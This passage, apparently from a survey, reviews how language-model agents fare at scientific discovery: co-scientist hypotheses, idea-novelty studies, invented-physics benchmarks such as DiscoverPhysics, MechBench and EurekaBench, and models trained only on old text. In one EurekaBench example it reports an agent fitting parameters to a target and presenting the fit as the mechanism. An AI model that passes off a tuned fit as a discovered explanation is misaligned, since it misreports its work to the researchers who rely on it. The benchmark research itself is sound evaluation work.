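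This became the model for literature-based discovery. A program looks for two terms, A and C, that no paper links to each other but that separate papers link to a third term, B. In a small controlled trial, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) found that fish oil did delay the onset of symptoms in the cold, though only in patients whose Raynaud's was not due to another disease.

Such chains are easy to find but hard to choose among. If a disease has known links to 50 bodily processes, and each process has links to 200 substances, there are up to 10,000 candidate treatments, nearly all of them useless. Swanson's achievement was largely to see that this one deserved a trial.

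Language models can make that choice with far more background knowledge. Google's co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), uses several agents built on one language model. Some propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, rates them much as chess players are rated, and uses the ratings to choose which to develop further. Biologists compared its proposals with laboratory results in three areas.

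The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of them inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. The drugs and their effects on cells were already in the literature, so only the match between drug and disease was new. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients, so this is only an early test.

In liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, the system proposed molecular targets, and drugs against some of them reduced scarring in small pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue. But a specialist quoted in *New Scientist* in 2025 objected that the drugs were already well known to counteract fibrosis. If so, a positive result was likely from the start and is weak evidence that the system can find something new.

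The third case attracted the most attention. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study small pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get into a cell, but the DNA does not encode one. The group had found, but not yet published, that these pieces of DNA take tails from many viruses and so reach many species. Co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days, while the group's research had taken years.

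Much of the answer was available to the system, although the unpublished result had not leaked. According to *New Scientist*, the system had been given the group's 2023 paper on how the elements steal viral tails. The researchers had assumed at the time that an element could use only tails made inside the same cell, so the remaining step was to drop that assumption. This step was useful and had held up experts, but the input already contained the concepts of shell, tail and theft. Comparing the system's two days with the group's several years is also misleading, because those years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis to be true.

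Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, produced a similar result in 2025. It proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for a common form of age-related blindness, and the drug made retinal cells in culture better at clearing debris. In all these cases, the laboratory work tested a new relation between things that already had names.

### Are the ideas any good?

Individual successes do not show how many poor proposals a system also made. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a larger and fairer comparison, using ideas for research on language models. They asked 49 researchers to write one idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. A language model put all the ideas into a common style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

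On a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility. The experts may not have submitted their best ideas, since on average they ranked their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

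The novelty ratings of proposals turned out to be a poor guide to results. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each received a randomly assigned idea from an expert or the model, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures. Reviewers of a finished project can see missing comparisons and weak effects that aren't apparent in a proposal, and the model's ideas seem to have had more of these problems.

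Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research proposals written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. A reviewer who rates a proposal's novelty without searching for its sources can easily miss this.

These studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced. *EurekaBench* (2026), a later test, points to a similar gap between doing well on a measure and contributing an idea. It scores agents on whether the mechanisms they propose predict well and whether they yield insights that could inform further research. The strongest agents came close to human scientists or passed them in predictive accuracy, but scored substantially lower for insight.

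### Is recombination discovery?

On one view, none of this is conceptual discovery. Swanson's hypothesis linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, and medicine already had both concepts. A program that combines existing terms searches only the hypotheses that other people's concepts can express. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring an established way of thinking, and transforming that way of thinking so that new kinds of idea become possible. Co-scientist's successes fall under the first two.

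The opposing position is that human novelty is also mostly recombination. Darwin combined Malthus's account of overpopulation with what breeders knew about selection. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) analysed the references of 17.9 million papers. The papers most likely to be highly cited drew mainly on conventional combinations of journals, plus a few unusual ones. Journals are only a crude proxy for concepts, as citations are for importance, but the pattern does not suggest that influential science usually starts from scratch.

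Even mass can be described as a recombination of a number, an object and the requirement that two terms cancel, all of which were familiar long before anyone put them together. If being a recombination disqualified a concept, hardly any conceptual discoveries would remain as a standard for judging machines.

The difference therefore lies in what a combination produces, rather than in its ingredients. Combining a number, an object and a cancellation produced something that people could measure, name and use in laws unrelated to collisions. Linking fish oil to Raynaud's disease produced a claim that a trial could settle, but medicine didn't need a new term to describe the result. By this standard, a recombination can be a conceptual discovery, but the hypotheses described here were not.

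A language model can define a new term in a sentence and specify in code how to measure it, whereas BACON.5 had no way to add a column for molecules. The restriction comes partly from the tasks. LLM-SR's score measures accuracy on one dataset, so a quantity that would also simplify ten other problems does not score higher, and reviewers score a research proposal before anyone has tried to build on it. Testing is also difficult because current models have already read about known concepts such as mass and energy, so nobody could credit them with proposing one. Only a new concept, or a model whose training text stops before the discovery, could provide a real test.

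## Testing AI agents on unfamiliar laws and hidden mechanisms

Researchers can prevent a language model from simply recalling the answer by testing it in a simulated world with invented physical laws. If gravity in that world falls off as 1/*r*^2.3, the inverse-square law the model learned in training is wrong there. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 do this, and most also let the agent choose its own experiments.

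Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built the 324 tasks in *NewtonBench* by altering known laws in 12 areas of physics. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area has three versions of a law at each of three levels of difficulty, and each version appears alone, in a simple system and in a complex one, which makes 27 tasks per area. PhysGym (2025) has 97 physics problems and lets researchers vary how much background knowledge the agent receives.

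Both tests largely give the agent the relevant variables, so a perfect score would show only that it can find a formula relating them. Even so, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reached only about 30% accuracy on NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that a very small amount of noise halved their performance.

### Twenty-two invented worlds

Wiemann and colleagues designed 22 worlds of moving particles in which finding the relevant variables is part of the problem. Some have forces that fade unusually quickly or slowly with distance. Others have a preferred direction in space, particles of several hidden kinds or particles that the agent cannot see. The test works as follows:

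1. The agent places test particles and chooses their starting positions, their velocities and the times of measurement. In some worlds it also chooses their masses or charges. A simulator returns the motion with some noise.
2. The agent can propose a law and have a tool fit its constants to the data. It has up to 16 rounds for experiments and fitting.
3. It submits a short explanation in words and a Python function that predicts motion.

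To pass, an agent must produce a function whose mean squared error on new particles is less than a tenth of the variance in their positions. Its explanation must also score at least 9 out of 10 on a rubric that people wrote for that world. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation.

The strongest of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% in a single attempt and 36.4% in at least one of five, and no other model passed more than 9.1% in five attempts. The single-attempt figure better indicates how useful an agent would be on a real problem, where nobody has a rubric to pick out the successful attempt.

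The choice of experiments often decided the outcome. In one world, a central force switches between attraction and repulsion in proportion to cos(π*t*/2). After 0.1 time units its strength has fallen by only about 1%, but after 2 units the force has fully reversed. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed that the velocities oscillated, took measurements over longer times and found the law in four rounds. In another, it settled after the first round on a 1/*r* force that didn't change over time. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, where that law looks correct, and submitted it with most of its rounds unused.

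### A world with invisible matter

The strongest models failed consistently on worlds with hidden structure. One such world contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones, all of which attract with a force proportional to 1/*r*. The agent can release five probes, which respond to the force but exert none.

Suppose the visible and invisible particles are equally strong. Far from the group, the total pull is then 30/20 = 1.5 times that of the visible particles alone. An agent can match this by making each visible particle 1.5 times as strong, but close to a visible particle the predicted pull is then about 50% too strong. Close to an invisible particle, a probe accelerates towards what looks like empty space. An agent could use this effect to find the invisible particles by releasing probes at rest in many places, subtracting the pull of the visible particles and seeing where the remaining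 accelerations point. Lines drawn in those directions from several probes near the same invisible particle would cross near its position.

None of the ten runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 proposed invisible particles. Opus 4.7 made the visible ones stronger to match the distant pull. In one run it measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than its law predicted, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 added a force that pulled everything towards the centre, or gave the visible particles fixed orbits. One of its explanations scored 2 out of 10, and the law behind it also made poor predictions.

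No run raised the possibility of invisible particles, and the required format cannot explain why. The format did make the right answer awkward to submit, because the final function could have at most five adjustable constants and ten positions in a plane take twenty numbers. But an agent that suspected invisible particles could have estimated the positions itself and written them into the code.

A second world shows the same weakness with a quantity much like mass. Its 30 background particles look alike, but their strengths are +1, +3 or −2, depending on their hidden kind. This world requires attaching a number to each labelled object, which BACON.5 had a rule for doing. All ten agent runs gave every particle the same strength. In two of them, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles differed, then discarded the result as overfitting. Thirty separate strengths do look like overfitting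 if one misses that they take only three values.

In a third world, the force changes from 1/*r*² at short distances to 1/*r* at long ones because space has an extra dimension curled up into a small circle. An agent could predict the motions well using a formula that includes this change but doesn't mention an extra dimension. It could also replace the curled-up dimension with a row of copies of the source, which is how the simulator computes the force. The motions alone do not favour any of these descriptions over the others.

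Wiemann and colleagues had a language model classify why 50 runs on the public worlds failed the prediction test. In 15 of them, the main problem was that the agent never considered the right kind of law. Another 10, including 8 by GPT-5.5, failed because the code handled close encounters between particles badly. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the law but failed on a particle that passed straight through the source. The pass rate therefore understates how often GPT-5.5 had the right idea.

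Many of the concepts behind the unfamiliar laws in these worlds are already known. Physicists have written a great deal about dark matter, the ether and extra dimensions, and Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they curated their worlds from such ideas. The models' training data almost certainly included discussions of invisible matter, yet the models didn't propose it when it was needed to explain the experimental data. Because the concepts are known, solving every world would show that an agent can recognise when a known concept applies, but not that it can invent one.

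### Distinctions that no experiment can settle

An agent can also fail because its data cannot determine the answer. If a force depends on *Aq*₁*q*₂, where *A* is a constant and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges of two particles, then *A* = 2 with *q*₁*q*₂ = 3 gives the same motion as *A* = 3 with *q*₁*q*₂ = 2. More measurements of the same pair will not show which values are correct. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that checks for this problem by calculating how the predictions respond to a small change in each parameter and looking for combinations of changes that leave every prediction the same. If no permitted experiment can distinguish between the possible values, the agent should stop searching and either report the ambiguity or ask for a different kind of experiment.

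Shetty and Braga-Neto applied this check to DiscoverPhysics and found that in two of the public worlds, the top explanation grade depends on a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 accurate laws submitted for those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem. Some of the gap between prediction and explanation in DiscoverPhysics therefore comes from the rubrics.

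The problem also affects science outside simulators. In a position paper on identifying structure, McCormick (2026) argues that when data consist of many indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms could usually produce the same observed relationships.

### Laws and mechanisms in MechBench

Yu, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, whose group also built SRHarness, designed *MechBench* (2026) to score agents separately on finding laws and finding mechanisms. 机器之心 (Machine Heart) reports that they took 16 families of real mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, altered them in scientifically meaningful ways, and removed the internal variables from the data. The agent receives the remaining observations and some scientific background, and has to recover both the phenomenological law and the mechanism. The benchmark has 512 problems, including a core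 set of 80.

Suppose a substance disappears at a rate of 0.3 per second. The mechanism behind this law could be a single reaction with that rate, or two reactions with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 that lead to different products. MechBench grades agents using probes, which are questions about internal quantities that the law does not determine, such as the amount of one of these products. But if the agent can observe only the original substance, both mechanisms fit equally well, and it would be unfair to mark one of them wrong. The designers therefore search for equally plausible alternatives to each altered mechanism and exclude ambiguous problems. This avoids the fault that Shetty and Braga-Neto found in DiscoverPhysics, provided that the search does not miss an alternative.

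These are the results on the core set, with the number of problems worked out from the percentages.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Laws recovered | 35.00% (28 of 80) | 72.50% (58 of 80) |
| Mechanisms recovered | 13.75% (11 of 80) | 47.50% (38 of 80) |
| Mechanism wrong although the law was right | 64.29% (18 of 28) | 43.10% (25 of 58) |

GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 45% of the mechanisms when the researchers gave it the correct law, and 13.75% when they didn't. Finding the law was therefore a large part of its difficulty, but not all of it. Laws and mechanisms both became harder to recover as the designers made more alterations. With five alterations, GPT-6 Astra recovered half of the laws and an eighth of the mechanisms.

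GPT-6 Astra's 38 mechanisms are among the best evidence that a current agent can posit quantities missing from its data. They are not evidence of a change of language, because each problem is a variation on a textbook mechanism and the scientific background suggests what kinds of parts to look for.

### Mechanisms in words

A mechanism stated in words is harder to grade than an equation. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduced MechHypoBench, which tests what a written hypothesis implies. The researchers took mechanisms from 244 scientific papers and paired them with 150 unrelated real datasets. The datasets supply the conditions, such as concentrations or process stages, and the mechanism generates the responses. The researchers also replaced terms that would have revealed the original paper.

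After analysing the data, the agent writes a hypothesis. A separate language model then reads only the hypothesis and predicts whether the response will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. This prevents the agent from scoring well on patterns it noticed but left out of its hypothesis.

| What the separate model read | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
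| The true mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| A hypothesis by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The first two rows show that the grader can usually draw the right conclusions from a correct description. The best agent's hypotheses scored clearly higher than mismatched ones, but on hard tasks they scored closer to the mismatched ones than to the true mechanism stated in words. Agents also lost marks for missing or invalid answers, which Xie and colleagues scored as empty hypotheses.

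The agents struggled partly because they missed patterns in data they already had. On a sample of 40 tasks, summaries of how the response varied with the conditions raised two agents' scores by 10 percentage points each, even though the summaries added no new observations.

*A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* reports an even larger gap between solving tasks and identifying mechanisms. Using only passive observations, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of tasks about systems with six variables, but it scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying which variables affected which. That score combines the share of true links that the model found with the share of its proposed links that were true.

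### Unsolved problems in EurekaBench

*EurekaBench* uses 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, unlike tests set in artificial worlds, whose designers know the answer. The problems come from neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, chemistry and computer science. One concerns how ice deforms in Antarctic ice shelves. An agent starts with a puzzling observation and can run experiments in a simulator or on open language models.

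The agent submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions and a record of its experiments. The scoring has three parts. The proposed mechanism must be consistent with basic facts of the field. The program's predictions are scored for accuracy. Two AI judges then decide which of 306 insights follow from the mechanism, such as why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. Specialists wrote these insights, drawing on recent research, open problems and their own ideas.

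| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems on which a basic fact was violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

On average, none of the seven agents surpassed human scientists in predictive accuracy, although the abstract describes agents as doing so. The two best came within 1.4 percentage points.

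The gap in insight is harder to judge because the questions draw partly on what scientists had already learned from their own mechanisms, which favours the human reference. An agent that discovered something else of value would get no credit. The human solutions also reflect the current state of research on each problem, whereas each agent had four hours and one graphics processor.

Other features of the grading favoured the agents. The judges could run further experiments to work out what a mechanism implied, and without those experiments Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Specialists who reviewed some of the work thought the AI judges were sometimes too generous. A fusion scientist preferred Fable 5.1's submission on a planned reactor to the others, but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than to a researcher's.

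In one of the reviewers' examples, a neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strengths of connections until its model matched the target response, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism. In another, the reactor problem, Fable 5.1 recognised that one result might be an artefact of the simulation, but did not change the setting that would have tested this. On two problems, Fable 5.1 did much better on insight when the researchers put the insight questions into its instructions, but a scientist facing a new observation has no such list of questions.

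### When the evidence contradicts a familiar law

An agent's knowledge of physics can also lead it towards the wrong answer. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of worlds whose variables have neutral names. One world in each pair follows a familiar law, and the other follows a slightly altered version. For example, gravity falls off as 1/*r*² in one world and as 1/*r*^2.3 in its twin.

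The agent sometimes found a better law and rejected it. In one altered world, drag was proportional to speed to the power 1.6. The agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but submitted linear drag because it was simpler. Here the usual preference for simple formulas favoured the textbook answer. The linear law still passed the prediction test. All five runs with this kind of drag passed, although only one recovered the altered law.

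In four of the five gravity runs, by contrast, agents found a power near 2.3. One agent inferred it from the slow turning of the orbit's long axis, which would not happen under an exact inverse-square law. But in only one of the five runs did the agent predict the orbits well enough to pass, perhaps because small errors in the constants build up over many orbits. In another family, agents found a simple conserved quantity that Chauhan had not meant to include, which exposed a flaw in the test.

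These runs show that an agent can predict accurately without finding the right law, or find the right law and still predict poorly. They do not show that prior knowledge caused the errors, because Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned runs. Only two of those were in familiar worlds, which leaves almost nothing to compare the altered worlds with.

Other studies report mixed results on how agents revise their beliefs. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, five agents received a partly misleading prior, and all five rejected the false part when the evidence contradicted it. One then defended its chosen measurement with physics that its own data ruled out. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of records of agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The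 second figure is hard to interpret by itself, because some agents may never have encountered a refutation.

### Exploring without a question

All these tests hint to the agent that there is something to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint. Its system, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invites it to explore. The agent can push and throw objects and build instruments such as pendulums and scales. Fourteen of the fifteen rooms have one altered law, and the other follows ordinary physics.

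In one room, a constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time. While holding a blue ball for a different experiment, GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start to move. It dropped its plan, timed the delay, tested whether pushing the blue ball would restart the delay, and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash also saw the red ball start moving again, but carried on with its original plan.

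GPT-6 Astra also designed a good test in another room, where a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping to the other colour. The test was to collide two red balls, which would both stay red if they swapped colours and both turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which supported the swapping explanation.

To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs in altered rooms, and the other eleven models never did. This difference depends heavily on the evidence requirement. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the reports and passed 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's on that check. One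 judge from the same company is weak support for so large a difference, though GPT-6 Astra may document its experiments much better.

Telling GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered, and giving it a clue about the room, raised its discovery rate to 28.6%. Part of its difficulty was therefore in choosing what to investigate, but it still failed in most runs with this help. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports on the ordinary room because they claimed altered laws or gave unsupported explanations of normal behaviour. One agent concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further across it, without allowing for the ball's speed before the push.

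### Budgets, human scores and newer models

Short runs may make agents look worse than they are, since scientists can work on a problem for years, but more time helps only if an agent keeps looking for experiments that could prove it wrong. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 turns in LongChang whether the limit was 100 or 500, and its discovery rate was no higher with the larger limit. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5's explanations hardly improved after four rounds, while Opus 4.7's kept improving up to sixteen.

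Human scores are the most important missing comparison for the invented worlds. Wiemann and colleagues tested only language models, so it is unclear how many of the 22 worlds a physicist would solve with the same tools. Invisible particles that were hard for Opus 4.7 may also be hard for people limited to sixteen rounds.

Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-5.4 passed 4.5% of the DiscoverPhysics worlds in five attempts, and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 36.4%. On MechBench, GPT-6 Astra recovered twice the share of laws that GPT-5.6 Sol did and more than three times the share of mechanisms. A failure to posit hidden particles in early 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the models available at the end of the year. Progress on EurekaBench was slower. Predictive accuracy rose from 41.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and insight rose from 25.9% to 29.4%. Anthropic's models improved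 more on insight, from 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 42.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

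## Testing models that have not read about the discovery

The language models in the previous section had read about ideas such as dark matter before being tested. One remedy is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it reaches the same idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested ending the training text at 1911 and seeing whether the model can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, 张 (2026) reports that Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI.

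In May 2026, a group of five researchers proposed a more detailed version, the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit the design of their system and the way they train it.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough and collects the knowledge that existed before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it later, but has no other source.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time were facing.
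4. The system can ask for experiments. The testers supply any result that people of the time could have obtained. If an experiment was not feasible then, they say so, and the system may design another.

The run ends when the system answers or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

The third step is hard to carry out fairly. The proposers warn against hints that depend on hindsight, but one of their examples is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this before 1905. It follows from Einstein's special theory of relativity, so the request would reveal the most surprising part of the answer.

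### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a small version of the idea with GPT-1900, part of a project called Machina Mirabilis. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and first learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists three further stages: training on more physics texts, training on examples of physics answers, and rewards for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the light given off by hot objects. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

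张 reports that Hla also gave the model the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in definite quantities of energy, now called photons. But the model failed in most attempts, and it often imitated the wording of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

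Einstein proposed that light carries energy in quantities proportional to its frequency. The answer about pulses leaves out this proportionality, which explains the effect. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts. A violet photon carries about 3.1, so even faint violet light frees electrons, but a red photon carries only about 1.8, so red light frees none, however bright. If pulses could be any size, bright red light should free electrons too.

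The phrase could also have come from the training text. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and in the 1890s physicist George Stokes described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses. Extending Stokes's idea to ordinary light would still be a sensible guess, but a much smaller step than inventing the idea.

Knowledge from after 1900 could have reached the model in at least two other ways. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely. The rewards may also have conveyed later knowledge. If the person or system assigning them has information about later physics, the rewards can push the model towards the right explanation without stating it.

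### Keeping later text out

More effort went into the cutoffs of two larger models. Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted it among the largest models of this kind. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters, and its training text stops at 1913.

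Later text gets into such a collection when documents are misdated or when old books include modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a program to recognise anachronistic phrases and removed the documents it flagged, but some later text remained. An early version of Talkie could list laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the full version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

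Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the model's vocabulary from the old text alone. In the stage that teaches the model to answer questions, every answer could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude, a modern model, wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge.

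They then asked the models about historical events from 1700 to 2025. One version of TypewriterLM correctly dated and explained 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it (about one in 1,168). The second figure is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because a model that recalls so few of the events it should know would also miss most of those that had leaked.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to a flaw in the library records, which can date a volume of a journal or other series to the year the series began. The model probably knew about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the journal of the House of Representatives dates from 1789. This flaw is a particular problem for a test on physics, because physicists publish in journals. The *Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798, so its volumes from the 1920s, which contain much quantum theory, could pass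 the same filter.

### Why failure is hard to interpret

Luo and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions from school science. Most of these have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
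| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. If such a model fails to find quantum theory, the most likely reason is that it can barely do physics, and we learn little from the failure about what language models can do in general. The comparison is somewhat unfair to models trained on old texts, because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in the style of 1800, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and the modern models' scores fell. Even so, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that the version of Talkie tuned for conversation seemed to struggle even with filling in missing text.

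Scarce and badly copied text is part of the problem. Text from before 1931 was all on paper, and the software that digitized it made many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such copies learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Both larger models were also trained mainly or only on English text, whereas Einstein and Max Planck published in German.

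Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. For now, only weak models can be tested fairly, because the models strong enough to make the test interesting were trained on text that describes the discovery.

An easier test for Talkie is learning to program in Python, a language created sixty years after the model's cutoff. Levine and colleagues showed it several example functions and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the example function encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and Talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but the rest of the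 decoder came from the example.

### Hiding the terms instead of the history

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the shortage of old text by testing ordinary language models. They restate landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask a model to solve them.

Removing a discovery's terms from a puzzle makes it possible to test strong models, but those models were trained on texts about the discoveries. For example, someone might ask what follows if two travellers always measure the same speed for a signal. That describes special relativity without naming it, and a model may recognise the description. The puzzle's writer also uses knowledge of the solution to choose which facts to include, so the model is given a problem that is already formulated.

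The tests differ in how much of the answer they supply.

| Test | What the model receives | What it still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 on light | The observations, and training on observations that conflict with the old physics | Energy in amounts proportional to frequency |
| GPT-1900 on gravity | Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator | Gravity as curved space and time, and its equations |
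| Einstein Test, if the testers mention time dilation | The fact that moving clocks run slow | The principles that imply it |
| AInstein | The problem, already formulated | The solution |

In the elevator thought experiment, a sealed box accelerates through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared. If someone inside lets go of a ball 1.2 metres above the floor, the floor reaches it in about half a second, the same time the ball would take to fall if the box were standing on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle. A test that describes this scene to a model therefore gives it most of the idea it is supposed to discover.

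### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could not have produced this idea. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction finds a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause or a new rule to explain it. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive jump to new axioms.

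General relativity is Zahavy's main example because there was so little data to learn from. Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass agree to about one part in a billion, and Newton's law had one known failure. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century faster than the law predicts, which is roughly a twelve-millionth of a full circle per orbit. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost no error to learn from.

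The model would also have had easier ways to reduce its errors on Mercury's orbit. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. In 1894, Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, which gives Mercury's orbit the right extra rotation. Symbolic regression could find that formula, which fits the orbit well but is the wrong theory. Zahavy's argument that induction alone is not enough is therefore convincing for general relativity. It applies less well to the photoelectric effect, where the old theory's predictions were plainly wrong.

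The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction is much harder to support. Zahavy offers no experiment that shows it, and concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. The model might also notice, as it would a bug in code, that the constant speed of light in electromagnetic theory conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Such a conflict signals a problem even when the data fit. Zahavy also accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with two to five examples each, tests the step from a few observations to an explanation. GPT-6 Astra recovered some of MechBench's hidden mechanisms, which is also abduction of a kind, though it had textbook mechanisms to draw on.

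The remaining argument is that Einstein imagined the physical sensation of falling, which a model trained on text has never experienced. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in. But a simulation of the elevator would only show that the ball takes half a second in both cases, which Newton's physics already predicts. Einstein went further and treated the match as a principle. AI-Newton found a closely related match, between two measures of mass, and discarded one of them as redundant.

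### A problem others had already posed

Zahavy's own history suggests a further reply, which is that Einstein did not start from nothing. Before 1905, physicists had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz had published equations that accounted for this, including one for the time *t*′ of a moving observer:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

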